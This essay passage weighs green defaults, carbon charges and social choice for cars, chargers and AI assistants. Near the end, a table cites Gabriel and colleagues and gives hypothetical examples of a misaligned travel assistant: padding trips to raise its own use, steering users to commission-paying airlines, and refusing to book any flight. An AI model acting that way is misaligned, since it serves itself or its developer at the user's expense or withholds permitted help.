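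The law lets Ben opt out of both his charger's default hours and his car's speed assistance, but makes the second much more tedious. He would only have to remove the default hours once, but would have to switch off speed assistance on each of his 500 trips a year. Jack Cousens of the AA, a British motoring organisation, nevertheless describes speed assistance as advisory in Highways News' *New car speed limiter demanded by EU cannot be turned off permanently*, because it beeps and flashes while the driver stays in control.

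The Commission also made manufacturers report how much people drive with the system on and off, and how often they override it. These reports provide a way to find out whether the default works, which few laws about defaults include. To protect privacy, the system is not allowed to keep a continuous record of speeding incidents.

These rules assume a human driver. When an automated system controls the speed, the car may switch off speed assistance without notifying anyone. Ben's self-driving car could therefore make the whole trip without it, and its speed would depend on the rules for automated driving and the profile he picked.

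### The button that Americans hate

Stop-start technology switches a car's engine off at a red light and back on when the driver wants to move. An ethics bot would do the same for a green owner, but carmakers have in effect already made that choice for most buyers. CBS News' *Trump administration moves to end "universally hated" start/stop feature for cars* reports that about two-thirds of new cars have the feature, and that most drivers who dislike it have to switch it off on every trip. It also cites an analysis that found the feature improves fuel economy by 7 to 26 percent, depending on driving conditions.

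No US law required automatic engine start-stop in cars. The EPA gave manufacturers that fitted it credits towards meeting greenhouse gas standards, so the government influenced the default by rewarding the companies that set it. In *President Trump and Administrator Zeldin Deliver Single Largest Deregulatory Action* (2026), the EPA announced the end of both the credits and the standards, and called the feature "almost universally hated".

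The feature remains legal. WhichCar's *US set to pull the plug on stop/start engine systems* predicts that it will become optional on some American cars and disappear from others. Drivers could already turn it off with a button, so the repeal mainly changes the manufacturer's incentive. If a company makes stop-start optional, both Ben and Anna can have what they want. If it drops the feature to save money, Ben no longer has to press the button, but Anna has to turn off the engine herself at every red light. A permanent off switch would have spared Ben the button press and let Anna keep the feature.

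### How strongly a default works

*Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) reports a randomised experiment on making green electricity the default, with 41,952 German households that visited an electricity supplier's website. Some visitors had to tick a box to get electricity from renewable sources, at a slightly higher price. Others found the box already ticked. Among those who bought a contract, about 7 percent took green electricity when they had to tick the box and about 69 percent when it was already ticked.

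Support for the Green party in a household's area predicted green electricity purchases only when people had to tick the box themselves. When the box was already ticked, many people bought green electricity even in areas with few Green voters. An ethics bot that learned from these contracts would classify many buyers as environmentalists because the box was ticked by default.

*Large and persistent effects of green energy defaults in the household and business sectors* (Liebe, Gewinner and Diekmann, 2021) studied Swiss suppliers that moved existing customers to a greener, slightly more expensive tariff unless they objected. Among more than 200,000 households and several thousand businesses, about 80 percent of customers stayed with the green tariff, and the default's effect lasted at least four years. The study found no sign that households used more electricity because they now thought of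 it as clean. Because the suppliers did not assign tariffs at random, the study is weaker evidence of cause than the German experiment, but better evidence that the effect lasts.

If 80 percent of a million owners left their cars on medium instead of fast, the fleet would emit 200,000 tonnes less a year, though this probably overestimates what a default could do for cars. Customers on a green electricity tariff have little to remind them of it after the first bill, because their appliances run the same, whereas a car on medium arrives 3 minutes later every time. Nest's customers could feel the difference when temperatures were set greener, and large numbers of them rejected the change. Charging hours are more like the electricity tariff, because a sleeping owner does not notice when the car charges.

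### Respecting owners or exploiting them

The usual defence of a green default is that a machine has to start on some setting, and an owner who dislikes it can change it. A manufacturer relies on owners' inertia whether it ships its cars on fast or medium, so on this view it might as well use that inertia to reduce harm.

The German result makes the defence harder to accept in full. About 62 in every 100 buyers would have had a different tariff if the box had been set differently. For those people, the contract is little evidence of what they wanted, so nobody can treat their silence as consent. They also paid more, and those who never noticed the box paid for a choice based on somebody else's values. A supplier that earns a better margin on green electricity has a financial motive to pre-tick the box, unrelated to the climate.

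The British charger rules are easier to defend because, unlike an ordinary default, they require the charger to ask owners whether they accept the preset hours, and those who accept often pay less, since many tariffs are cheaper at night. But if every appliance opened with a questionnaire, people would click through without reading, and the preset settings would work like ordinary defaults.

Expiring overrides raise a different worry because they wear people down by making them repeat a choice. If Ben switches off speed assistance every morning, he is making an active choice, and by the hundredth morning the car's designers can be fairly sure that he means it. Making him repeat it can still be justified when his reason is temporary, such as being late, or when the harm is serious enough that legislators could have banned the override but chose not to. Speeding near pedestrians is a better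 example of such harm than washing towels at 60 degrees.

A default also protects people whose circumstances the legislator did not foresee. A nurse on night shifts may need to charge her car at 5 pm, and a parent with a sick child may want a hotter wash. They can override a default by pressing a button, whereas under a prohibition they would have to apply for an exemption. However, people with no good reason can override the default just as easily.

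### When the utility changes the setting

On a hot day in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours, so they could not lower the temperature, the television station Denver7 reported. The customers had joined a voluntary programme that paid them $100 for enrolling and $25 a year to let Xcel turn down their air conditioning when demand was high. They could normally override the change, but not that day, because Xcel had declared an energy emergency.

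The customers had agreed to the programme and taken the money. But they were also used to an override that worked, and a person who signs up in spring may not think about being ill at home in a heatwave. Anna's lock on her car raised the same problem, but she would control the lock herself, whereas in Colorado the company did.

The British regulations settle this in the owner's favour. A charger must be able to change when or how fast it charges in response to outside signals, a service known as demand side response, but the owner must be able to override these changes. The charger must refuse an override only if it could endanger somebody's health or safety.

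Letting owners override the utility makes cuts in demand less dependable. If a utility needs to cut demand by 100 megawatts and expects a third of owners to override, it has to enrol enough machines to cut 150 megawatts, which it can usually do by paying more people to join. But in an emergency on the hottest afternoon of the year, many owners may want cool air enough to override. If demand then exceeds supply, the power can fail for everybody, including people who agreed to a warm house.

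That threshold is the best argument for a lock, but it doesn't apply to most climate policy, where each extra kilogram of emissions adds a little more harm. A utility that wanted to cut emissions could let every annoyed customer opt out and lose very little. If it needs a lock for emergencies, it could pay owners more to accept one and exempt homes where heat is dangerous. People who would never give up control could then join a version that pays less and has no lock.

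### Charging owners for the harm

A carbon charge works without a prescribed setting. The government sets a price on each kilogram of CO2, the owner pays it, and the machine does whatever the owner prefers at that price. Ben doesn't have to become greener, and nobody has to read his emails to check whether he has. Petrol taxes already work this way, whatever legislators intended them for, since a driver who burns more fuel pays more.

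At the damage estimate used earlier, Ben's extra half kilogram does about 10 cents' worth of harm. A charge that matched the harm would be 20 cents per kilogram, or roughly 46 cents on a litre of petrol. If Ben values his time at $15 an hour, the 3 minutes he saves by driving fast are worth 75 cents to him, so he pays the 10 cents and still drives fast. Only an owner who valued time at less than $2 an hour would switch to medium because of the charge.

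An economist would call this the right result, because the charge made Ben take the harm into account and he found that his time was worth more. The same charge could change other choices that he would give up more easily. The table's figures for charging and idling are invented, like those for the trip.

| Greener choice | What the owner gives up | CO2 avoided | Charge avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
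| Medium instead of fast | 3 minutes | 0.5 kg | 10 cents |
| Slow instead of medium | 5 minutes | 0.3 kg | 6 cents |
| Engine off during a 5-minute wait | A little comfort | 0.15 kg | 3 cents |
| Charging overnight instead of at once | Almost nothing | 2 kg | 40 cents |

Ben would probably let an electric car charge overnight to save 40 cents, as long as the price of electricity reflected how clean it was each hour. A legislator who regulated each of these choices would have to guess how much every owner minded the rule, whereas owners already know and can weigh that against the price.

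It also rewards Anna. At 20 cents a kilogram, she pays 44 cents for her slow trip and Ben pays 60 cents for his fast one. If the government divides the money equally between them, each gets 52 cents back. Anna gains 8 cents a trip, or $40 a year, and Ben loses the same amount. Under a purely voluntary system, she would earn nothing for driving slowly. The people harmed by the exhaust still get none of the money.

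The main objection to the charge is that the rich can pay it more easily. To make Ben slow down, it would have to exceed 75 cents for half a kilogram, or $1,500 a tonne. A driver who values an hour at $60 gains $3 from the same 3 minutes and would keep driving fast. Ben would therefore lose 25 hours a year and the richer driver none, although both cars do the same damage. Under a mandatory medium setting, each would lose 25 hours.

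Returning the money in equal shares partly addresses this. Rich people generally emit more, so they would pay more than they got back, and many poorer people would gain money. But a poor person with a long commute and an old car may still pay more than the rebate. Equal shares also don't address the objection that wasting fuel is wrong and that nobody should be able to buy permission to do it. Ben might even feel less uneasy about driving fast once he had paid for it.

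The weight of the objection depends on the size of the charge. At 10 cents a trip, inequality hardly matters, because almost nobody, rich or poor, would change speed. It matters a great deal if legislators want a charge to achieve what a speed rule would, because they would then be relying on people with less money for most of the reduction.

### Germany's rules for self-driving cars

Germany was the first country to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively. Its government set up an ethics commission in 2016. The commission reported a year later, and its rules became the basis of the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 (Kirchmair, 2023, *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*).

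The act sets some rules that owners cannot change. A self-driving car must obey the traffic rules without help and have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. An owner therefore cannot have a car set to hit old people rather than young ones, and the act rules out the bigoted settings that worry Bracanović.

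The act does not state whether the car should hit one person to spare three. The commission had rejected weighing one victim against another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Kirchmair criticises the legislature for regulating such dilemmas only in part. He argues that they must be settled by law, not by companies or individuals. He also argues that the state's duty to protect life makes minimising harm important, potentially even where this means trading some lives for others. Where the act gives no rule, the manufacturer's programmers have to choose.

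Most of the relevant environmental law is older than the self-driving car. German traffic rules forbid drivers to run an engine unnecessarily, so a self-driving petrol car that warmed itself up in the courtyard on a winter morning would presumably break the law, whatever its owner had chosen. No rule covers the choice between the three driving styles. The act ranks human life above property but has no rule for weighing Ben's 3 minutes against half a kilogram of CO2, so the manufacturer defines the profiles and Ben chooses among them.

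## Who should decide how much is left to owners?

Under Germany's act, the manufacturer defines the driving profiles and the owner picks one. A legislature, regulator, car company or referendum could narrow or widen that choice. Even if Ben has a good claim to choose how his car drives, he may have no claim to decide how much choice owners should keep.

### Owners, manufacturers and fleet operators

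Owners know things that nobody else does, such as whether they are late and how much they mind the cold. They also pay for the machine, and where a setting affects only them, nobody seems to have a better claim to choose it. But if owners decided how much exhaust they may put into other people's air, they would be weighing their own interests against other people's. An owner may do this fairly, but the people who breathe the exhaust have no particular reason to count on it.

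Manufacturers have a practical claim to decide, because their engineers know what each setting does and can correct a mistake in every car overnight. AI developers are in a similar position when they publish rules for their assistants. But a manufacturer has to please its buyers, and it has much less reason to please pedestrians and foreigners, who buy nothing from it. In *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan argue that the public should not leave ethical choices to engineers, even well-meaning ones. They compare the choices in a car's software to bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, which many regulators banned because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other cars.

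Anyone can see a bull bar, but a bias in software may show up only in statistics from thousands of cars. For example, one model's crashes might kill two pedestrians for each passenger, while another model's kill seven. A wasteful driving style is easier to detect, because an inspector can drive the car round a test track in each driving profile and measure how much fuel it uses.

A robotaxi passenger doesn't own the car, so the company that runs the fleet decides how it drives, when it refuels or charges, and whether passengers see a menu. Suppose a petrol robotaxi earns $30 an hour when it is busy and petrol costs $1.50 a litre. On the 20 km trip, driving at medium speed instead of fast saves about 33 cents' worth of petrol but loses 3 minutes, or $1.50 in fares. The company would therefore drive both Anna and Ben fast on a Friday evening and at medium speed at four in the morning, when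 the car would otherwise stand idle.

The operator can say that it pays for the energy and is responsible for accidents. It is also easier to regulate than thousands of separate owners. But it works for its shareholders. Passengers who dislike its choices can only take another company's taxi, if there is one, and pedestrians can't even do that. The operator could let passengers choose a driving style, which would give them some control during the ride. When the car is empty on the way to the next pick-up, saving energy doesn't make any passenger less comfortable, although the next customer may have to wait longer.

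### Legislators and experts

An elected legislature has a claim to decide because citizens choose its members and can replace them, and because its rules bind everyone. Its main weakness here is that many people harmed by a car's emissions can't vote in its elections. Its decisions about machines may also be short-lived. While a catalytic converter stays on the car after an election, a new government could require a software update that changes how every car drives.

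Experts, such as the members of Germany's ethics commission, have knowledge and time to think. They can estimate how much harm a tonne of CO2 does, but they can't work out from that estimate how many minutes Ben should give up to prevent that harm.

Bonnefon and colleagues describe two specialist bodies in medicine that weighed the same considerations very differently. Before 2016, two American programmes each used a points system to match kidney donors with patients. One gave 3 points to a patient at the same hospital as the donor and 2 to a patient aged 17, while the other gave 25 and 100. Bonnefon and colleagues take such differences as a sign that the programmes were making disputed moral choices, and they think laypeople could understand most of the criteria well enough to judge them.

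Experts also need the public's cooperation, because people who dislike a rule can refuse to use the machine. Bonnefon and colleagues call this the ethical opt-out. They take no position on whether to respond by changing the rule or by trying to change people's minds, but both require finding out what people will accept.

Buyers can opt out, which gives them power over the rules but not the authority to set them. Ben can keep his old car if the rules annoy him, but a farmer abroad can't opt out of the effects of car emissions. Legislators have to take Ben's likely refusal into account, as they do with tax evasion, but they needn't treat it as a reason to give him more say over the rules.

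### Polls, votes and assemblies

Etzioni and Etzioni think polls are too unreliable to show what society wants. Answers change with the wording and order of the questions, who asks them and where, and people asked the same question twice often give different answers.

The Etzionis also doubt that a machine could follow a community's shared standards. People belong to several communities at once, and when American courts tried to judge obscenity by community standards, people disagreed about what was obscene. People who share an abstract value can also disagree about how to apply it. The Etzionis observe that many people agree the environment deserves protection but disagree about whether to idle at stop signs or drive more slowly than the law requires. Ben's car has to be programmed to handle both situations. The Etzionis concede that some kind of polling may be unavoidable for machines that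 whole communities use, such as smart cameras in public places. A city's own fleet of robotaxis might also qualify.

The Moral Machine, a website that Iyad Rahwan's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in 2016, showed how much answers vary between countries. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Overall, people preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was weaker in a group of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries. People in poorer countries were more willing to spare pedestrians who crossed the road illegally, and people in very unequal countries were more inclined to save those of high status.

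The visitors were volunteers, not a representative sample, and the site didn't ask about emissions. Even so, the results suggest that a manufacturer will struggle to find one set of human values to install in every car it sells. Even a clear popular preference can lack authority. People generally chose to save the young over the old, but German law forbids a car to make that distinction.

A referendum avoids some of the trouble with polls, because everyone answers the same question and knows that the answer counts. But before voting, few people will study what half a kilogram of CO2 does. A citizens' assembly is meant to address this by giving a small group, drawn by lot, time to hear evidence and argue. Nobody elected its members, though, so the government can ignore them. In 2020 the 150 members of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate proposed lowering the motorway speed limit from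 130 to 110 km/h, and President Macron declined to adopt it.

Some people worry that asking the public about machines' moral choices will scare people away from the machines. Bonnefon and colleagues tested this in a survey that 369 Americans completed. Some read about crash dilemmas before giving their opinion of self-driving cars, and others afterwards. Among the 264 who had never heard of such dilemmas, reading about them first made no discernible difference to how safe they thought the cars were or how likely they were to buy one. Environmental questions, such as those about idling and air conditioning, are presumably less frightening than questions about crashes.

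### Whose views, measured and combined how

Anyone who wants a machine to follow society's values needs a procedure for finding them. Seth Baum's *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) identifies three choices that every such procedure involves: whose views count (*standing*), how to find out what each person's views are (*measurement*), and how to combine them into one (*aggregation*). Designers have to make these choices before the procedure starts, because even a vote on who may vote requires an existing set of voters. American women, for example, first won the vote when men voted to give it to them.

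Baum gives the example of choosing between driving fast and saving energy. He cites a study that found that the energy self-driving cars use per mile varies by 13 percent depending on how they are programmed. If a car learns its driving style from its occupants, only they have standing. Engineers who design it this way exclude foreigners, perhaps without ever discussing whether they should count. Such unnoticed decisions seem to be common. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, observe that methods for aligning AI with human values often combine people's views only implicitly or indirectly.

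Baum illustrates the problem of measuring values with an imagined environmentalist who drives fast. Her car will drive fast if it learns her values by recording her driving, but save energy if it learns them from a questionnaire. A designer who picks the questionnaire because it gives the greener answer has made the ethical choice that the procedure was supposed to keep designers from making.

The method matters even more for harm in the distant future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies that measured how much less people value future gains and losses than present ones. The results ranged from a discount rate of −6 percent, which makes the future count for more than the present, to an infinite rate, which makes it count for nothing. Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured people's preferences. Even ordinary rates lead to very different conclusions. $100 of damage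 a century from now counts as $37 today at a rate of 1 percent a year, but only 76 cents at 5 percent.

People with a stake in the answer can exploit all three choices. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) lists ways to do so, including giving standing only to allies and asking loaded questions. A carmaker could do both, without lying, by asking only its own customers whether they want "a responsive drive". Baum adds that designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good influence from bad. They can't get it from society's combined values, because the influence changes those values.

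### People without a vote

The result of a vote on emissions can depend on who has standing to vote. In the earlier version of the courtyard example, two car owners each lost 1 unit by switching to eco, while eight people abroad gained 2 each. Eco loses 2–0 if only the owners vote, but wins 8–2 if all ten people do.

But giving everyone an equal vote can also produce very bad decisions. When Ben drives fast, billions of people each lose a minute fraction of a cent. If they all voted in their own interest, they would outvote him, as well as anyone who wanted to boil a kettle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a possible remedy from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, who showed that a majority vote produces the greatest total benefit if each person's vote counts in proportion to their stake. In the courtyard, eco then wins by 16 to 2. On the 20 km trip, the dollar's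 worth of time Ben saves outweighs the 9 cents everyone else loses in total, so he may drive fast. Someone would still have to measure the stakes, which brings back the argument over how much harm a tonne does.

Foreigners can at least speak for themselves, but no country is likely to let them vote on its traffic rules. A legislature could still count harm abroad at full value when it sets a price on carbon.

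Future people can't be asked what they want, so Baum suggests proxies, living people who speak for them. Two honest proxies might disagree about whether people born in 2090 would prefer a cooler climate or a richer economy. Future people may also vastly outnumber the living, so with equal votes their proxies would decide everything. But if nobody represents them, Baum expects a machine that learns from the living to give their interests little weight, because people generally care less about the distant future.

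Animals pose a similar problem. Researchers can watch a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they would have to guess its views on traffic policy. It may be easier to consider how emissions affect animals than to work out their opinions. Baum notes that the two approaches can lead to the same behaviour. A car that gives future generations a say may drive as efficiently as one whose designers decided that those generations' welfare counts.

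### Five citizens and one number

Suppose society has decided to impose a minimum weight, and five citizens want it to be 1, 4, 7, 20 and 40 minutes per kilogram of CO2. The median is 7 and the mean is 14.4. On the 20 km trip, a minimum between 6 and about 17 rules out the fast style, and a higher one also rules out the medium style.

| How the views are combined | Minimum weight | Fastest style allowed |
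|---|---|---|
| Median | 7 | Medium |
| Mean | 14.4 | Medium |
| Median, if the fifth citizen says 100 instead of 40 | 7 | Medium |
| Mean, if the fifth citizen says 100 instead of 40 | 26.4 | Slow |
| Median, after adding two proxies who each want 40 | 20 | Slow |

With the mean, one citizen can make every car in the country drive slowly by exaggerating. The citizen who wants 1 can't do much in reply, because claiming 0 lowers the mean by only 0.2. The mean therefore favours those who want a high number, unless the procedure sets an upper limit. With the median, exaggerating achieves nothing, because the fifth citizen could change the result only by claiming less than 7, which would lower the median.

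The median, 7, would also win a vote against any other number. The citizens who want 7, 20 and 40 would prefer it to any lower number, and those who want 1, 4 and 7 would prefer it to any higher one. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that this holds for any odd number of voters if everyone's preferences are "single-peaked", meaning that each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it.

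Preferences about emissions may not be single-peaked. Someone might want a strict rule but think a mild one is worse than none because it annoys drivers for nothing. Suppose three citizens rank no minimum, a minimum of 7 and a minimum of 20.

| Citizen | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 7 | 20 |
| Second | 7 | 20 | None |
| Third | 20 | None | 7 |

No minimum beats 7 by two votes to one, 7 beats 20, and 20 beats no minimum. If the citizens vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever arranges the votes decides the result. Discussion might help by getting people to think about the question in the same terms, which is a point in favour of citizens' assemblies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence from polls taken after group deliberation is consistent with this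 effect, though researchers need more.

The median, however, ignores how much people care. The result is still 7 even if the fifth citizen's home is about to flood and the first three hardly mind what the rule is. The mean doesn't measure strength of feeling reliably either, since anyone can claim a big number. It also fails if someone holds what Baum calls a protected value, which they refuse to trade for anything else. A person who thinks no amount of time could justify polluting has in effect an infinite weight, which makes the mean infinite. The median counts that person as one more high answer.

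The last row of the table shows how much the required style depends on who has standing. Adding two proxies for future people changes it from medium to slow, even though nobody has exaggerated and none of the original five has changed their mind.

### Sen's liberal paradox

Even after society has set a minimum, leaving the remaining choices to owners may have a downside, because personal freedom can conflict with what everyone prefers, as the economist Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He argues that some matters, such as whether to sleep on one's back or belly, should be entirely up to the individual, even if a "nosey" majority objects.

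In the courtyard case, E stands for eco and C for comfort, with Anna's car listed first. EC means that Anna's car is on eco and Ben's is on comfort.

| Rank | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | EE | CC |
| 2 | CE | CE |
| 3 | EC | EC |
| 4 | CC | EE |

Anna most wants both cars on eco. If only one car can be on eco, she would prefer it to be Ben's, perhaps because his engine is dirtier. Ben most wants both cars on comfort. Anna's self-denial irritates him so much that he would accept a cold car if that made her heat hers.

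Anna prefers eco for her own car and Ben prefers comfort for his, whatever the other does. So if each controls their own car, the result is EC, with Anna's car in eco and Ben's in comfort. But both prefer CE, where the settings are swapped.

Ranking the outcomes for society leads to a circle. CE is better than EC because both people prefer it. EC is better than CC because only Anna's car differs and she prefers eco. CC is better than CE because only Ben's car differs and he prefers comfort. Sen proved that no rule can always avoid such circles if it accepts every possible set of preferences, gives each of at least two people the final say over some personal choice, and follows preferences that everyone shares. Respecting people's rights may therefore sometimes mean giving up a result that everyone would prefer.

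One reply is to discount "meddlesome" preferences, which are preferences about other people's personal choices. If we ignore Ben's wish about Anna's car, only his preference about his own car counts, so he prefers EC to CE. Anna and Ben no longer both prefer CE, and the paradox disappears.

Another reply is that Anna and Ben can make a deal in which he uses eco if she uses comfort. Neither has a right taken away, because each gives it up freely. But once Anna's car is warming up, Ben would rather warm his too, so the cars would have to check each other's settings, as in the ten neighbours' agreement. Even if the deal held, the result would be odd, because the environmentalist would be running her engine while her neighbour was cold.

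Other critics say that Sen's theorem misrepresents rights. They think Ben's right is just control over his own settings, and that it implies nothing about how society should rank the outcomes. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) agrees that control matters and that the usual formulation in social choice theory leaves it out. But he insists that it also matters whether people get what they would choose in their private lives, and says that considering only control doesn't resolve the paradox.

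Sen also doesn't think we can resolve the conflict by comparing how strongly people feel. Ben's private choices belong to him even if Anna cares about them more than he does. Sen thinks personal liberty and shared preferences should each limit the other. How much each should count depends partly on what trade-offs the people involved would accept.

### Meddling or a complaint about harm

The paradox assumes that each car's setting is a private matter. *Liberty and welfare* (2010) quotes Sen's example of a private choice, having pink walls instead of white, "other things remaining the same for him and the rest of society". Ben's exhaust doesn't meet this condition, because it changes the air other people breathe. Mill's harm principle also allows society to at least consider limiting it.

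Ben's objection to Anna's setting, by contrast, is plainly meddling, since she harms nobody by leaving her engine off. If only her choice is protected, the circle disappears, because the theorem needs two people with protected choices. Anna's right to choose puts EE above CE and EC above CC, and their shared preference puts CE above EC. Society's ranking is then exactly Anna's, which is harsh on Ben because it puts his last choice, EE, first. His own wish to interfere with her car helped to produce this ranking. If we ignore that wish, the ranking is no longer settled, and society has to weigh his comfort against the harm his exhaust does.

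Anna may be meddling as well. We could find out by asking whether she would still object if Ben warmed his car with a battery charged from solar panels. If she wouldn't, her complaint was about harm. If she would, because she thinks people should put up with a little cold, she would be judging how he lives, and a liberal procedure could ignore that objection. Many people probably object for both reasons and have never had to separate them.

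Even a genuine complaint about harm doesn't settle the matter, because the harm may be too small to justify a rule. CO2 hardly harms Anna herself. She is speaking for people abroad and people not yet born, though nobody appointed her to. Her complaint may still be right, but how much it counts should depend on how much they are harmed, not on how angry she is.

### Fair rules for people who disagree

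Anna and Ben may never agree about how much nature matters. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that reasonable people who are free to think for themselves will go on disagreeing about what makes a good life. He concluded that the basic rules of their society should rest on principles they can accept from within their different outlooks, and he called this agreement an overlapping consensus.

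Rawls was thinking of constitutions, but the idea also applies to smaller questions such as car settings. Anna can't expect Ben to accept a rule on the grounds that a frugal life is nobler, but she can appeal to the damage exhaust does to other people's health and livelihoods, since he wants protection from such harm too. Ben may answer that avoiding so little harm isn't worth 3 minutes, which is a reason Anna can understand and dispute.

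Iason Gabriel applied Rawls's ideas to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He discusses three ways to look for such principles: seeking an overlapping consensus, perhaps around human rights; combining people's views through democratic methods; and using Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks what rules people would choose if they didn't know who they would turn out to be.

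Behind the veil, Anna and Ben wouldn't know whether they would own a car, live on a flood plain or care about the climate, so they would have to consider who loses as well as how much. A dollar usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. If the people harmed would get more than about eleven times as much good from a dollar as Ben would, the 9 cents of damage would outweigh the dollar's worth of time he saves. Anna and Ben might then prefer the medium style, even if the estimate of $185 a tonne is correct.

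Someone still has to decide who is behind the veil, so the question of standing remains. In Rawls's theory, people don't know which generation they belong to, so they have a reason to protect future people. But he designed the theory for a single society and dealt with relations between countries separately. If only Americans are behind the veil, they have no such reason to protect a farmer in Bangladesh. Rawls also left animals outside the theory, although he thought cruelty to them was wrong.

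A fair procedure may still decide against Ben, but he would have a reason to accept the result if he could understand why it was reached and try to change the rule at the next election. If a manufacturer quietly chooses the default, he can do neither, even if he would have picked the same style.

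## What do AI assistants do when a user's wishes burden others?

A carmaker can list its few driving styles in a menu. An AI assistant, a language model that does tasks on a computer, can do almost anything a person could do online, so no menu can list its choices. People already use assistants to shop, book travel and control the heating at home. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its assistant pay for a sweater or a hotel room. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of the company's release notes, the user approves the payment after reviewing the merchant, the items, the total and the card, a list that does not include emissions.

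Suppose Ben asks his assistant for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. It finds two, which take equally long. (The figures are invented.)

| Flight | Price | CO2 per passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper | $240 | 420 kg |
| Cleaner | $255 | 300 kg |

The cheaper flight saves Ben $15 and adds 120 kg of CO2, which does about $22 of damage at $185 a tonne. Other people therefore lose more than Ben gains, unlike when he drove fast and the time he saved was worth more than the damage. One ticket rarely changes how many planes fly, so the 120 kg is an expected effect, just as buying one chicken in Kagan's example rarely changes how many the butcher orders.

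Ben's request is lawful and clear. His assistant could book the cheaper flight without comment, mention the other flight, or try to steer him towards it.

### Aligned with Ben or with everyone

AI researchers call a system aligned if it pursues the goals people want it to pursue. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where the system's goals are consistent with its operator's regardless of the effect on anyone else, from social alignment, where they are consistent with the goals of society, taking into account everybody the system affects. Ben counts as the operator here, although the paper uses the word for whoever creates, runs and controls the system, and these may be different parties.

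Direct alignment can fail because the operator hasn't worked out what they want or conveys it badly, or because the system carries it out badly. If Ben forgets to mention his suitcase and the assistant books a fare with a $40 baggage charge, that is a failure of direct alignment. If it books exactly the ticket he wants but this burdens other people, any failure is one of social alignment. Better engineering can prevent the baggage mistake. Korinek and Balwit treat the other case as a problem for governance because it is a conflict between people.

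They ask a socially aligned system to strike the balance society would choose between the user's wishes and harm to others, not to avoid all such harm. In principle, a designer could write that balance as a social welfare function, which gives every outcome a score. A function that simply adds up gains and losses in money would score the cleaner flight about $7 higher.

But society has no complete set of scores, and Korinek and Balwit doubt that it ever could, because no method of combining people's rankings is sure to produce a consistent one unless a single person dictates it. They instead use a partial ranking, which covers only the choices on which people generally agree. Almost everyone would rank a third flight that cost $255 and emitted 420 kg below the other two, so an assistant that booked it would violate social alignment. But people disagree about whether saving $15 justifies 120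 kg of CO2, so the partial ranking leaves the first two flights unordered. An assistant could book either without violating the ranking, which means that social alignment gives the least guidance on the choices that divide people like Anna and Ben.

Sometimes people disagree about a choice but agree that everyone should be free to make it. When they don't agree on that either, Korinek and Balwit want governments and other institutions to work out an answer. Flying is probably one of these cases. Korinek and Balwit also expect larger groups to agree on less, which would make agreement on carbon dioxide difficult because it harms the whole world.

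Until recently, societies governed AI only through its operators, by forbidding people to have a machine do what they may not do themselves. Korinek and Balwit think societies increasingly need to impose norms on AI systems directly, since some operators ignore the rules and others can't fully control their systems. Such norms may also be easier to enforce. Bias was hard to prove when loan officers decided who got credit, but an investigator can test a lending algorithm. A regulator could likewise send a travel assistant a thousand requests and record which flights it books.

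### The developer as a party

The company that made the assistant may also want something that suits neither Ben nor society. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) count four parties: the user, the assistant, its developer and society. They call an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense in any of six ways. The examples below apply their list to Ben's trip.

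| Favoured | At the expense of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | It books the first flight it finds, to finish the task sooner |
| Assistant | Society | It talks Ben into extra trips, so that he will use it more |
| User | Society | It saves Ben a dollar by adding a tonne of CO2 |
| Developer | User | It recommends an airline that pays the developer a commission |
| Developer | Society | It advertises weekend flights because they bring in revenue |
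| Society | User | It won't book any flight, even to a parent's deathbed |

An assistant is also misaligned if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone, for example by booking the wrong day. Gabriel and colleagues deliberately don't count favouring the user over the developer as misalignment. They don't think an assistant would be unethical just because strong privacy protections made it unprofitable.

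Gabriel and colleagues object to an assistant favouring its user over society only when it does so "disproportionately", because an assistant is presumably allowed some partiality towards the person it assists. Putting a user's $1 ahead of a tonne of emissions is surely disproportionate. Whether putting $15 ahead of 120 kg is disproportionate depends on principles that, in their view, should come from a fair process of public deliberation. They add in a footnote that "society" may include the environment, animals and future generations, but they leave a systematic study of those claims to later work. Their account therefore identifies the conflict over Ben's flight but doesn't resolve it.

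### Personalisation within bounds

*Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) proposes letting users tailor language models to their own values within limits that others set. The limits have three tiers, and nobody may override a tier above their own.

| Tier | Who decides | Example for a travel assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed restrictions | The law, which the model's provider must enforce | Never book with a stolen card |
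| Optional restrictions and requirements | The provider of the model or of the app | Always show each flight's emissions |
| Personal requirements | The user | Put the cheapest flight first |

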